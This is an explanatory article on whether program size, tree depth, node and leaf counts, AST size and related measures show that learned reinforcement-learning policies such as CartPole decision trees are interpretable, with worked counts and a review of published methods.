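# Program size, tree depth and node count as measures of how interpretable a policy is

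## Learned policies as trees and programs, and what "interpretable" means

Program size, tree depth and node count measure how big a decision rule is. Researchers who train software to control something (a cart, a racing car, a character in a game) often report one of these numbers as evidence that a person could understand the learned rule. The practice belongs to interpretable reinforcement learning, which tries to replace large neural networks with rules short enough to read.

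Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks one of the available actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The goal of training is to maximize the total reward, and the result is a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action for each state it can observe.

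CartPole is the field's standard toy task. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a frictionless track. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation page for a common software version, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle, or after 500 steps, so 500 is a perfect score. An older version stops at 200 steps.

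### Three ways to write a CartPole policy

A neural network passes the four numbers through layers of weighted sums and outputs a score for each push. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) uses a standard network with two layers of 64 neurons. With four inputs and two outputs, this network has 4,610 adjustable numbers. Every decision uses all of them, and hardly any has a meaning a reader could put into words.

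A decision-tree policy is a tree of yes-or-no tests on the state, with an action at each leaf. To find the action, a reader starts at the top and compares one state variable with a threshold at each node, going left if the test is true and right if it is false, until they reach a leaf. Vos and Verwer got near-optimal CartPole scores from a tree with four leaves. They explain that if the pole is leaning and turning the same way, the policy pushes that way, and if it leans one way while turning the other, the policy pushes towards the side it leans to.

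A programmatic policy is a policy written as a program, in a general language or in one built for the purpose. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, print this one for CartPole:

```
if (fold(+, h0) - peek(h3, -1)) > 0
then 0
else 1
```

Here `h0` is the recent history of the cart's position and `h3` that of the pole's angular velocity. `fold(+, ...)` adds up the last few readings, `peek(..., -1)` fetches the latest one, and actions 0 and 1 push the cart left and right. So the program sums the cart's recent positions, subtracts the pole's current angular velocity, and pushes left if the result is positive. Programs from two versions of the search averaged 183 and 143 out of 200 on the older CartPole. The task counts as solved at 195, and the neural network that guided the search scored 197.5.

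### Distillation

Trees and programs are awkward to train. The usual methods improve a network through small changes to its parameters, but moving one threshold or swapping one test in a tree changes the action for whole regions of states. Vos and Verwer found a way to train trees on the reward, but the more common approach is distillation, which means training a simpler policy to imitate a neural network.

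*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known method of this kind for trees. VIPER runs a trained network, records the states it passes through and the action it takes in each, and fits a tree to those pairs with an ordinary classification algorithm. It then runs the tree, labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken, adds these pairs to the data and fits a new tree. After a number of rounds it keeps the best tree. Training on the tree's own states matters because a slightly wrong imitation drifts into situations that the network never meets. Verma and colleagues, whose search for programs works on the same principle, give the example of a half-trained steering program that drives into a wall. The network never does this, so a record of its driving doesn't show what to do next.

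VIPER also weights each state by how much the choice of action matters there. The weight is the total reward the network can expect from that state onwards, minus what it could expect after first taking the worst available action. Where the choice matters little, the weight is close to zero, and the tree does not need tests to reproduce the network's choice. The weighting made the tree much smaller on the Atari game Pong, where Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes for a perfect score with it and 7,967 with an older method that lacked it. A tree's node count therefore depends partly on the training method. Vos and Verwer's *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still fall short of the best trade-off between size and score.

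A tree distilled from a network can be a loose imitation of it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 5,023 and the network scored 8,898. On LunarLander, a simulated landing, the tree did better than the network, 233 against 149. Reading such a tree explains the tree's own behavior, which is enough if the tree replaces the network. But if the network stays in control and the tree is only a surrogate used to explain it, even a reader who understands the tree perfectly may be misled about what the network will do.

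### Simulatability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many papers call their models interpretable without justification, and argued that the word covers several different ideas. The one most relevant to size is simulatability. In its strictest form, it requires that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. In Lipton's more practical version, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output.

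A tree can meet one of these demands without meeting the other, because a reader doesn't need to read the whole tree to get one answer. A balanced tree with 16 leaves contains 15 tests, and a reader uses 4 of them to find an action. One with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, and the reader uses 10. Lipton therefore suggests two senses of simulatability, one based on the computation needed for a single output and the other on the total size of the model. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) applies both senses to policies, as working out one action and understanding the whole policy.

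Lipton grants that what counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition also limit how far people can disagree about it. On Lipton's account, no linear model, rule list or decision tree is interpretable just because of its type, and a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Later work has mostly used this idea to justify small trees. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), which presents a method for learning tree policies, cites Lipton and describes "sufficiently small" trees as simulatable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes a limit on tree depth as the way to "ensure" simulatability. "Ensure" is a strong word here, because a depth limit bounds the work of finding one answer, but a tree ten tests deep can still have 1,024 leaves. Limits on depth or size also don't show whether the tests make sense.

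Lipton calls this last property decomposability, meaning that each part of a model has an intuitive explanation. The CartPole tree does well here because anyone can understand "the pole leans left". Verma and colleagues' program is a harder case, even though it is about as short as a program can be. Cart position and angular velocity are both familiar quantities, but the program subtracts an angular velocity from a sum of distances, and it is not obvious what the result measures.

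Policy papers also apply Lipton's definitions to reinforcement learning, which Lipton left aside. Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, where a model labels each case separately. In reinforcement learning, a policy's action helps determine the next state, which the policy then has to deal with. Someone who can work out any single push correctly may still not know where two hundred pushes in a row will take the cart. Neither sense of simulatability covers this closed-loop behaviour, which is the behaviour over time as the policy acts and the environment responds.

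### Evidence from people, and substitutes for it

The obvious way to find out whether people can understand a model is to test them. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the possible evaluations by how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task with the model's help, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Participants might be shown a model and an input and asked to predict the output, or shown the output too and asked what would need to change for the model to give a different one. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher instead measures a formal property of the model, such as its number of leaves, as a proxy for human understanding because it is easier to obtain.

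Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies, which save money, time and ethics approvals, but consider them most appropriate once somebody has validated them, for instance in experiments with people. They also allow proxies for methods that are not yet mature, and where experiments on people would be unethical. Showing that one method yields sparser models than another assumes that someone has already shown sparsity to be the right thing to measure. More generally, they say that a claim should match its evaluation. A well-supported claim might therefore be narrow, and one of their examples concerns how well a decision tree of depth less than 4 helped doctors to identify pneumonia patients under the age of 30 in the United States.

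Few policy papers have met this condition. Verma and colleagues wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments", and argued instead that their programs were compact and readable by construction. Eight years later, Ringer and Tokic used the number of leaves as a proxy for interpretability and pruned a CartPole tree from eight leaves to six without lowering its score. They concede that a larger tree may be more readable than a smaller one if its attributes are easier to understand, and that only user studies can establish how pruning affects readability.

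### What do sixteen leaves show about a reader?

Vos and Verwer state the usual practice: "To maintain interpretability, we limit the trees to 16 leaf nodes." A tree within this limit contains at most 15 tests, and a patient reader could list the whole policy as at most 16 rules. Meeting the limit does not show how well a reader would understand the policy.

What "interpretable" means depends on what the reader wants to do with the policy, such as predict its action in a given state, describe its strategy, find a fault, or change it safely.

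Prediction is the easiest to test and the most directly connected to size, since the reader can make a mistake at each condition on the path through the tree. *ReShap* (2026) tested it by showing fifty participants situations from Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree and asking them to infer which action the tree would choose. The experimenters recorded accuracy and response time, then asked for a trust rating on a five-point scale. A participant could get every answer right by following the branches, without understanding the purpose of the policy's actions.

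Describing the strategy means saying in general terms what the policy does. Vos and Verwer describe their four-leaf tree this way. In all four cases, the advice amounts to pushing towards the side the pole leans to, which would need only two leaves. If the other two leaves matter, it must be because of their exact thresholds, which the description leaves out. So a good description can be a poor guide to particular actions. For a harder task, in which the pole starts out hanging down, Vos and Verwer show a tree that they think may be too large to interpret completely, but they could still describe what it does when the cart is far to the left or far to the right, and noticed that the two parts mirror each other. Questionnaires measure this kind of understanding only indirectly. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had participants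 rate statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow", which records whether people feel they understand.

Faults are harder to find, because a policy can have a perfect score and a short text and still go wrong. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a bouncing ball off the floor. The tree earned the maximum reward. Using an automated solver, they then found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not have this fault. Once they had the failing case, the tree's legible form helped them trace it by hand to a region of states where the tree takes a clearly bad action.

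Changing the policy safely requires even more, since the reader must foresee how an edit will affect behaviour everywhere else. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats editability as an aim in its own right, as its title indicates. In the Pong case, the repair added only one node at the top of the tree, with a safer action for the bad region. Bastani and colleagues checked the repair by running the solver again rather than relying on the tree's small size. In under five seconds, the solver proved that the repaired policy never loses the simplified game.

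## The counts defined and computed on one small policy

A limit of 16 leaves is one way to cap a policy's size. Papers also report total nodes, depth, lines of code and distinct tests, and the same policy can look small by one count and large by another. A CartPole rule short enough to count by hand shows how far the counts diverge. The rule pushes the cart right if the pole's angle plus half its angular velocity is above 0, and left otherwise. Positive values mean the pole is leaning or swinging to the right. So the rule pushes right when the pole leans right, unless the pole is swinging back to the left fast enough. The counts do not depend on how well the rule balances the pole.

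### Three versions of the rule

As a program, the rule takes three lines:

```
if angle + 0.5 * angular_velocity > 0
then right
else left
```

Its only test is an oblique split, which means a test on a weighted sum of several state variables instead of on one variable.

A tree of single-variable tests can only approximate this rule. On a plot of angle against angular velocity, the boundary between the two actions is a slanted line, but single-variable tests can only cut the plot horizontally or vertically, so the tree approximates the line with a staircase. Suppose the tree first sorts the angular velocity into eight bands, with boundaries at −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 radians per second, and then compares the angle with one threshold per band. In the band from 0.1 to 0.2, for example, a good threshold is −0.075 radians, where the slanted line crosses the middle of the band.

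The sorting takes 7 tests and the angle comparisons take 8, for a total of 15. In the six inner bands, the staircase stays within 0.025 radians of the line, or about 1.4 degrees, compared with the 12-degree tilt beyond which the game ends. Halving that error takes about twice as many bands, and 16 bands need 31 tests.

The last version moves the test into a helper, a named function that the programmer defines somewhere else:

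```
if tipping_right(state)
then right
else left
```

The helper's definition is `tipping_right(state) = angle + 0.5 * angular_velocity > 0`, so this program picks the same action as the weighted sum in every state.

### Leaves, nodes and depth

The leaf count is the number of endpoints, or leaves, in a tree. Each leaf holds an action. The total node count is the number of leaves plus the number of tests. Depth is the number of tests on the longest path from the root (the test at the top) to a leaf.

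In a tree of yes-or-no tests, the leaf count fixes the number of tests and nodes. The smallest tree is a single leaf with no tests. Replacing a leaf with a test that has two leaves below it adds one test and, on balance, one leaf. Any larger tree can be built by repeating this step, so a tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests and 2L − 1 nodes. The staircase tree has 16 leaves, 15 tests and 31 nodes. Bastani and colleagues' 31-node Pong tree is therefore the same size as the 16-leaf trees that Vos and Verwer allow.

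Papers apply these identities loosely. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* gives the maximum number of nodes for K leaves as 2K, a harmless overcount by one. Confusing leaves with nodes matters more because it changes the size by a factor of about two. Vos and Verwer trained a tree with a limit of 32 leaves for the CartPole variant in which the pole starts hanging down, and report that it has only 29 nodes. If 29 is the total, the tree has 15 leaves. If they meant 29 leaves, which seems likelier given the limit, it has 57 nodes.

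The leaf count limits the depth but does not determine it. Each extra level can at most double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth D has at most 2^D leaves. A tree with L leaves therefore has a depth of at least log₂ L, rounded up. Its depth is at most L − 1, which occurs when one path runs through every test in the tree. With 16 leaves, the depth can be anything from 4 to 15.

The staircase policy can be written as a tree of depth 4 or depth 15. In the balanced tree, three tests find the velocity band and a fourth compares the angle with that band's threshold. The deeper tree is a chain. It first tests whether the angle is above 0.175, the highest of the eight thresholds, and if so pushes right whatever the velocity. If not, it tests whether the velocity is at most −0.3, and if so pushes left. It then checks whether the angle is above 0.125, then whether the velocity is at most −0.2,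 and so on down the staircase. Both trees have the same 15 tests and 16 leaves, and choose the same action in every state. Neither depth gives the average path length, which also depends on how often each state comes up.

### Counting the text of a program

Programs need other counts. One is AST size, the number of nodes in the program's abstract syntax tree (AST). This tree contains the program's operators, variables, constants and actions, arranged to show which operation applies to what. Here, each `if`, operator, variable, constant, action and function call counts as one node, but brackets and the part of a definition that names a helper don't count.

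The weighted-sum program has 10 nodes: `if`, `>`, `+`, `angle`, `*`, `0.5`, `angular_velocity`, `0`, `right` and `left`. The helper version has 5: `if`, `tipping_right`, `state`, `right` and `left`, and the body of the helper has another 7. If a programmer writes the staircase tree as nested `if` statements, each test takes four nodes (the `if`, the comparison, the variable and the threshold) and each leaf takes one, so a tree of 31 nodes has an AST size of 76.

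The number of distinct predicates is how many different true-or-false tests the policy applies to the state, and the number of distinct variables is how many state variables it mentions. The number of lines of code depends on the layout, which here puts each test, action and helper definition on its own line. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent routes through a program. In code without loops or compound conditions, it equals the number of `if` statements plus one. For a tree written as nested `if` statements, it always equals the leaf count, so it adds no information. The evidence on whether it predicts how well people understand code comes from ordinary software.

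Logic programs have a count of their own. In a language such as Prolog, a program is a list of clauses which state that one thing holds if certain others do. The textual complexity of such a program P, written Sz(P), is the total number of occurrences of predicate symbols, function symbols and variables. Researchers defined it for experiments on how well students understand logic programs. In this style, with `:-` meaning "if", the weighted-sum rule becomes:

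```
push_right(A, W) :- greater(plus(A, times(0.5, W)), 0).
```

The clause contains two predicate symbols, four occurrences of variables and two function symbols. Logicians usually treat constants as functions without arguments, which adds two more and brings Sz(P) to 10. The staircase tree needs one clause for each of the 8 paths that end in a push to the right. Each clause has 3 symbols for its head and 3 for each of its four tests, so the total is 8 × 15 = 120.

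| Count | Weighted sum | Staircase tree, balanced | Helper version without the body | Helper version with the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST size | 10 | 76 | 5 | 12 |
| Tests | 1 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves | 2 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Total tree nodes | 3 | 31 | 3 | 3 |
| Depth | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Distinct predicates | 1 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Distinct state variables | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lines of code | 3 | 31 | 3 | 4 |
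| Cyclomatic complexity | 2 | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Textual complexity Sz(P) | 10 | 120 | 6 | 16 |

The cyclomatic complexity of 3 in the last column adds up two routines, since a helper without branches has a complexity of 1.

A node count can also weight symbols differently. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, searched for control formulas and gave a weight of 1 to each variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication, 2 to a division, 4 to a logical "and" or "or", and 5 to an `if`. They took these weights from a commercial program for fitting formulas to data, and suggest that the engineers who will receive a policy could set their own. They list no weight for "greater than", although their formulas could contain it, so the weighted-sum program would have a count of 13 plus the weight of that comparison.

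In their version of the cart-pole task, though, a policy may apply any force between −10 and 10 newtons. The policy can then use `angle + 0.5 * angular_velocity` directly as the force, without an `if`, for a count of only 5. So the set of allowed actions affects the count too.

### How much one node can hold

The weighted sum is a tiny tree by every count of tree nodes, because a test counts as one node whatever it contains. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) states that a standard tree is an oblique tree in which each test gives all variables but one a weight of zero. It also notes that single-variable trees often become overly deep when the true boundary is slanted. Oblique tests avoid the extra depth by putting more arithmetic into each node.

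Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, rely on this way of counting. They prove that a maze with k obstacles in d dimensions always has an optimal tree policy whose depth is at most proportional to log k + 2^d. They define a policy's complexity as its depth and allow each test to be a linear function of the whole state. By that definition the CartPole rule has a complexity of 1, as would a test on a weighted sum of a hundred variables. Kohler and colleagues object that the argument does not show that such trees are interpretable. The theorem limits how many tests a reader must work through, but not how hard each test is.

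Researchers disagree about whether tests on one variable are easier to read than tests that combine several. *EVOTER* (2022), which presents a method for evolving rule sets, discusses a CartPole rule that compares 0.11 times the cart's velocity with 0.87 times the pole's angle. This rule also has 10 AST nodes under the convention above. A four-level tree of single-variable tests only roughly approximates it, and *EVOTER* calls that tree "much more complex and difficult to understand". *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) prefers single-variable tests. It contrasts the roots of two CartPole trees. One root tests whether the pole's velocity is at most −0.800, and the other feeds a weighted sum of all four state variables into a function that returns a probability. Each root is one tree node, but the first contains 3 AST nodes and the second contains 18.

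The two judgments are compatible. In *EVOTER*'s example, a single comparison of two variables replaces a whole tree, whereas the sums in the other example involve four variables and appear at every split. A node count favours oblique tests in both cases. *EVOTER*'s measure has the same bias, because it compares the number of conditions in a rule set with the number of tests in a tree, and one condition may contain two coefficients and an exponent.

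Constants raise a similar problem. Replacing 0.5 with 0.4837219 leaves every number in the table unchanged, even though far fewer people can multiply by the new constant in their heads. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald measures a formula's description length in bits, which grows with the precision of the coefficients as well as their number. Kohler and colleagues measure size in bytes, which also increases with every printed digit. AST size does not, so if a language has operations for picking out single digits, one very long constant can in principle store a table of actions for thousands of states and still count as one node.

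### Primitives and helper code

AST size also depends on the language's primitives, the operations it supplies ready-made. Verma and colleagues' CartPole program, `if (fold(+, h0) - peek(h3, -1)) > 0 then 0 else 1`, has 12 nodes. Three of them belong to `fold(+, h0)`, which adds up the recent cart positions. If the history holds five readings and the language has no `fold`, the programmer must fetch each reading separately and add them up, which takes 19 nodes instead of 3. The program then has 28 nodes but behaves the same.

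A helper works like a primitive that the policy's author has added. The helper version is half the size of the weighted sum if the helper's body is left out, but larger if the body is counted, at 12 nodes against 10. Leaving the body out makes sense for readers who know what `tipping_right` means. Counting it makes sense for readers who don't, because they can't work out any action without reading the definition.

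The helper reduces the node count only when the policy uses the test more than once. Writing the test out in full takes 7 nodes each time, so n uses take 7n nodes. Defining the helper takes 7 nodes and each use takes 2, for a total of 7 + 2n. One use takes 9 nodes with the helper and 7 without, and two uses take 11 with it and 14 without. A paper that leaves out helper bodies therefore makes its policies look smallest when a helper is used only once and saves no nodes.

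Library code can hide many more than 7 nodes. Kohler and colleagues found that when library calls hid the arithmetic, policies of the same type measured almost the same size, even if one had far more parameters than another. They therefore unfold every policy into plain sequential code before measuring it.

### Redundant branches

A tree can contain tests that don't affect its action. Suppose a test checks whether the angle is above 0.1, and both leaves below it output "push right". A single "push right" leaf can replace all three nodes. The tree then has one fewer test and one fewer leaf, but its action is the same in every state. The leaf count therefore depends on how the tree is written, and two trees that compute the same function from states to actions can have different leaf counts.

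Learning algorithms routinely produce such tests. Ringer and Tokic say that their procedure for distilling a network into a tree has no penalty for unnecessary splits, and that pruning can create more of them by removing the alternative actions. In Vos and Verwer's method, each leaf holds a probability for every action during training, but keeps only the most probable action at the end. Two sibling leaves with different probabilities may therefore end up with the same action. Vos and Verwer merge such leaves in all their trees, including those they made with VIPER for comparison. Ringer and Tokic do the same after each pruning step. They also describe the leaf count as "invariant to syntactic variations", but their merging step contradicts this because it lowers the count without changing any prediction.

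Merging sibling leaves removes only the most obvious redundancy. A policy might push towards the side the pole leans to when the cart is left of the middle, and otherwise towards the side the pole is turning to. A tree that tests the cart's position first needs 3 tests and 4 leaves. A tree that tests the lean first has to repeat the position and turning tests in both branches, which takes 5 tests and 6 leaves. No two sibling leaves in the larger tree give the same action, so merging can't shrink it.

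McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, measured how common such duplicates are among classification trees. For a dataset about whether people were arrested again within two years of leaving prison, they listed every tree of depth 3 or less that came close to the best possible score, and found 12,785 on average. After they excluded trees in which a final test leads to the same prediction either way, 3,913 were left. These computed only 2,135 different functions, so almost half of them were duplicates.

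Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, define two trees as equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. They prove that checking this takes at most polynomial time in the size of the trees. Finding the shortest logical formula for a function is much harder in general, and they show that the minimization method McTavish and colleagues used takes exponential time on some trees. Someone who simplifies a policy can therefore confirm quickly that its behaviour is unchanged, but has no equally fast way to find its shortest form.

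Programs can also have more nodes than they need. Rewriting the condition `angle + 0.5 * angular_velocity > 0` as the equivalent `angular_velocity > -2 * angle` reduces the program from 10 nodes to 8. Hein and colleagues included some simplification in their search, such as replacing the sum of two constants with a single constant. A search without this step may give a higher complexity for the same policy.

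### The invariance theorem

Information theory has a standard reply to the worry that size depends on the language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. According to the invariance theorem, which Grünwald explains in plain terms, the choice between two general-purpose languages A and B changes this length by no more than a constant:

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

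Here K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for the data x in language A, and c depends on the two languages but not on x. The theorem applies to policies because a computer stores each state variable with finite precision, so the number of possible states is finite and a string can list the action for each.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in language A that carries out instructions written in language B. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest program for x in B gives a program in A that prints x, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

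This is reassuring for long programs. But *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that c can be arbitrarily large, and that it then has a very great effect on short strings. The weighted-sum program is 58 characters long when written on one line. If the interpreter takes 10,000 characters, the theorem allows the shortest versions of the policy in two languages to differ by 10,000 characters, more than 170 times the length of the program. The same difference would be 1 percent of the length of a million-character program.

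*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) observes that designing a language for a particular string can give that string almost any complexity. For example, a language with a primitive called `balance` that stands for the whole CartPole rule would reduce the policy to a single node. `tipping_right` has the same effect to a lesser degree.

Grünwald gives two reasons why the ideal measure is not usable in practice. First, no program can find the shortest program for every string, so authors can only report the length of the program their search found. Second, with little data, the result may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax. The usual remedy is a more restricted language in which the shortest description can be computed, but the same formula can still have a long description in one such language and a short one in another.

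Most policy languages, including trees of single-variable tests, are restricted in this way, so the theorem, which requires general-purpose languages, does not cover them. For the slanted CartPole boundary, a staircase with n bands needs 2n − 1 tests, so the count grows without limit as the approximation improves, while the weighted sum stays at 10 AST nodes. Leaf counts are easier to compare between trees that use the same variables and the same kind of test, once redundant leaves are merged.

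## How reinforcement-learning papers use the counts, and what they test with people

Researchers consider a policy's size at different stages. Some choose a language that permits only certain kinds of policy. Others penalize extra nodes during training, set a maximum size before training, or report the policy's size after training. Most describe their policies as interpretable, but few had people read them.

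### Restricting the language

Verma and colleagues write that the programming language and the "sketch" together characterize what they consider interpretable. A sketch is a grammar that lists the forms a program may take. For their main experiments, in a car-racing simulator called TORCS, the sketch allows `if` statements that choose between PID controllers, which are standard in engineering. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and adds up three terms, which depend on the current error, the sum of recent errors, and how fast the reading is changing.

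Their search found a program for the accelerator that uses only two of the 29 available sensors, engine speed and the car's distance from the middle of the track. If the car is almost exactly in the middle, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and otherwise for 0.40. It then computes the acceleration as

3.97 × (current error) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed)

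where each error is the target minus the engine speed. The sketch lets an `if` choose only between whole controllers, so the program has to write this formula out twice, with nothing changed except the target. By the counting rules used for CartPole above, it has 66 AST nodes. If the program could choose the target first and then use the formula once, it would need 43.

The sketch doesn't limit length, because an `if` can contain further `if` statements. A program with a thousand branches would fit the grammar and so, by this definition, would be interpretable. Verma and colleagues control size through their search, which tries shorter templates first and allows at most five nested `if` statements. When two programs have lap times within a second of each other, the search keeps the one with fewer `if` statements.

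On the easier of two tracks, the chosen program took 1:01.56 per lap and the best program without any `if` took 1:01.60, so the simpler program would have been good enough by the one-second rule. On the harder track, branching saved about six seconds per lap (2:38.87 against 2:45.13). The neural network was much faster on both tracks, at 54.27 seconds and 1:49.66.

Restricting the language had other benefits. Without the sketch, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race. The programs also completed all four unfamiliar tracks that Verma and colleagues tried, while the networks crashed on every one. These are good reasons to restrict the language, but they are not evidence that people understand the programs.

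### Making size a cost during learning

Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, describe an algorithm that grows a tree one split at a time, and only when a split promises enough extra reward. The tree starts as a single leaf. For each action, the leaf stores a Q-value, which estimates the total future reward after taking that action. It also keeps separate estimates for a number of possible splits, as if the leaf had already been divided. The value of a split is

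V × (g_L × v_L + g_R × v_R)

Here V is the share of time steps in which the policy reaches this leaf. v_L and v_R are the shares of those visits that would go left and right. g_L and g_R are the expected gains from using the best action on each side instead of the leaf's current one.

Suppose the policy reaches a leaf in 20 percent of time steps. A possible split would send half of these visits to each side, and would raise the expected reward by 3 on the left and by nothing on the right. The split's value is 0.2 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.3. If this is above a threshold, the algorithm makes the split. Otherwise it lowers the threshold very slightly and continues training. After every split, the threshold returns to its starting value, so a higher starting value makes it harder to add tests. Roth and colleagues found that raising the starting value shrank the trees with little loss of reward,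 until it was so high that the tree could not grow enough during training and the reward collapsed.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Trees grown by an earlier method averaged 194.2 nodes and a reward of −75.73. The new algorithm's trees averaged 20.2 nodes and a reward of −18.59 when its settings were tuned for reward. They had 7 nodes (three tests and four leaves) and an average reward of −27.20 when it was tuned for size. That average includes one failed run out of ten. The other nine averaged −18.825, almost the same as the 20.2-node trees.

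The 7-node trees may be small partly because of the available actions. Roth and colleagues added an optional set of actions that includes "move directly towards goal". A tree with this action needs no tests to locate the goal.

They openly assume that people find smaller trees easier to interpret, and rely on that assumption from then on. In support, they cite chess experts who struggled to understand a program that explained itself with a complex decision tree, and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's finding that people prefer simpler explanations when all else is equal. But the chess example is about trees that are far too complex, and preferring an explanation is different from understanding it. Neither piece of evidence shows whether a 7-node tree is easier to understand than a 20-node one, which is the choice this algorithm offers.

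### Fixing a budget in advance

A fixed size limit is simpler, because every method gets the same maximum and can be ranked by score. After comparing methods at 16 leaves, Vos and Verwer varied the limit to see how small a tree could be without losing performance. Trees needed 4 leaves for near-optimal scores on CartPole, 8 on a small grid maze with slippery ice, and 16 on a task that involves swinging a pendulum upright and balancing it. For the harder CartPole variant, in which the pole starts hanging down, they give 64 leaves in the text but at least 128 in the caption of the figure showing the same results.

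With either number, a budget of 16 leaves is generous for CartPole and too tight for the harder variant. On the harder variant, trees within the budget averaged 414 and 444 points with the two training methods, compared with 517 and 599 for the two neural networks. Vos and Verwer don't base the limit of 16 on any test with readers. A tree with a near-optimal score on the harder variant would be at least twice the size of their tree with a 32-leaf limit, which its own designers already struggle to read.

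*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) instead limits trees to a depth of three, so each has at most seven tests and eight leaves. Its algorithm first calculates the expected future reward from each state under the current tree. It then searches for the best tree given those values, discarding groups of trees once it proves that none of them beats the best one found so far. It repeats these two steps and keeps the tree with the highest return.

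The depth limit helps this search as well as the reader, because the algorithm has to check which leaves each state could reach, and a shallow tree has few leaves.

Trees of depth three were enough for some tasks but not for others. On a normalized scale where higher is better, Xiong and colleagues' trees scored 0.997 on a wireless-network benchmark with 6,825 states, but −1.008 on tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, even though their version of the game has only 2,424 states. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how large a tree a task needs.

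They also write that the shallow depth "ensures human comprehension". Their example is a tree for a game in which a tiger chases an antelope on a 5×5 grid. The state is the row and column of each animal, and the tiger can move in four directions or wait. They say the tiger "moves upward when positioned below the prey", and the test for this is whether the tiger's vertical position is at most 0.4. On a scale from 0 to 1, that means the bottom two rows. But the test doesn't use the antelope's position, so a tiger in the second row from the bottom passes it even if the antelope is in the bottom row.

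The description gives the policy a sensible purpose, but this test doesn't quite fulfil it. Xiong and colleagues know the method and the tree well, and the tree has at most seven tests, yet their summary would still mislead someone trying to predict the tiger's next move. So a small depth lets readers check a description against the tree, but the description can still be wrong.

### Reporting size as a result

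VIPER's node counts appear in many later papers on interpretable policies, but Bastani and colleagues collected them because they wanted policies that a computer could verify, an aim they contrast with earlier work on interpretability. Smaller trees are easier to verify. On Atari Pong, the researchers calculated how far the readings in a given state could change before the tree might pick a different action. This took less than 3 seconds per state for VIPER's 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the 7,967-node tree from the older method.

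Node count is therefore a tested proxy for this purpose. But the evidence applies to a computer, which can work through 769 nodes reliably, whereas a person might get tired or lose their place. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction. It calls VIPER's trees explainable, because one can always find the rules that lead to an action, but says that deep trees are not simulatable, because people cannot do the computations themselves.

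In Bastani and colleagues' paper, the same method produced decision trees of very different sizes. In a version of CartPole where the cart has to move to the right while balancing the pole, a 3-node tree with a single test got a perfect score. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes, too many to fit on a page, and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

Ringer and Tokic start with large trees and report how much they can prune. With a limit of 1,024 leaves, even the CartPole trees grew far larger than the task needs, so an unpruned leaf count partly reflects the limit the researchers set. On a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the trees never grew past 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048.

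Their own pruning method runs the policy and counts how often it visits each node. It then removes the least-visited nodes and measures the reward again. If the reward has fallen too far below that of the previous tree, or below an overall minimum, the method restores those nodes and tries removing half as many.

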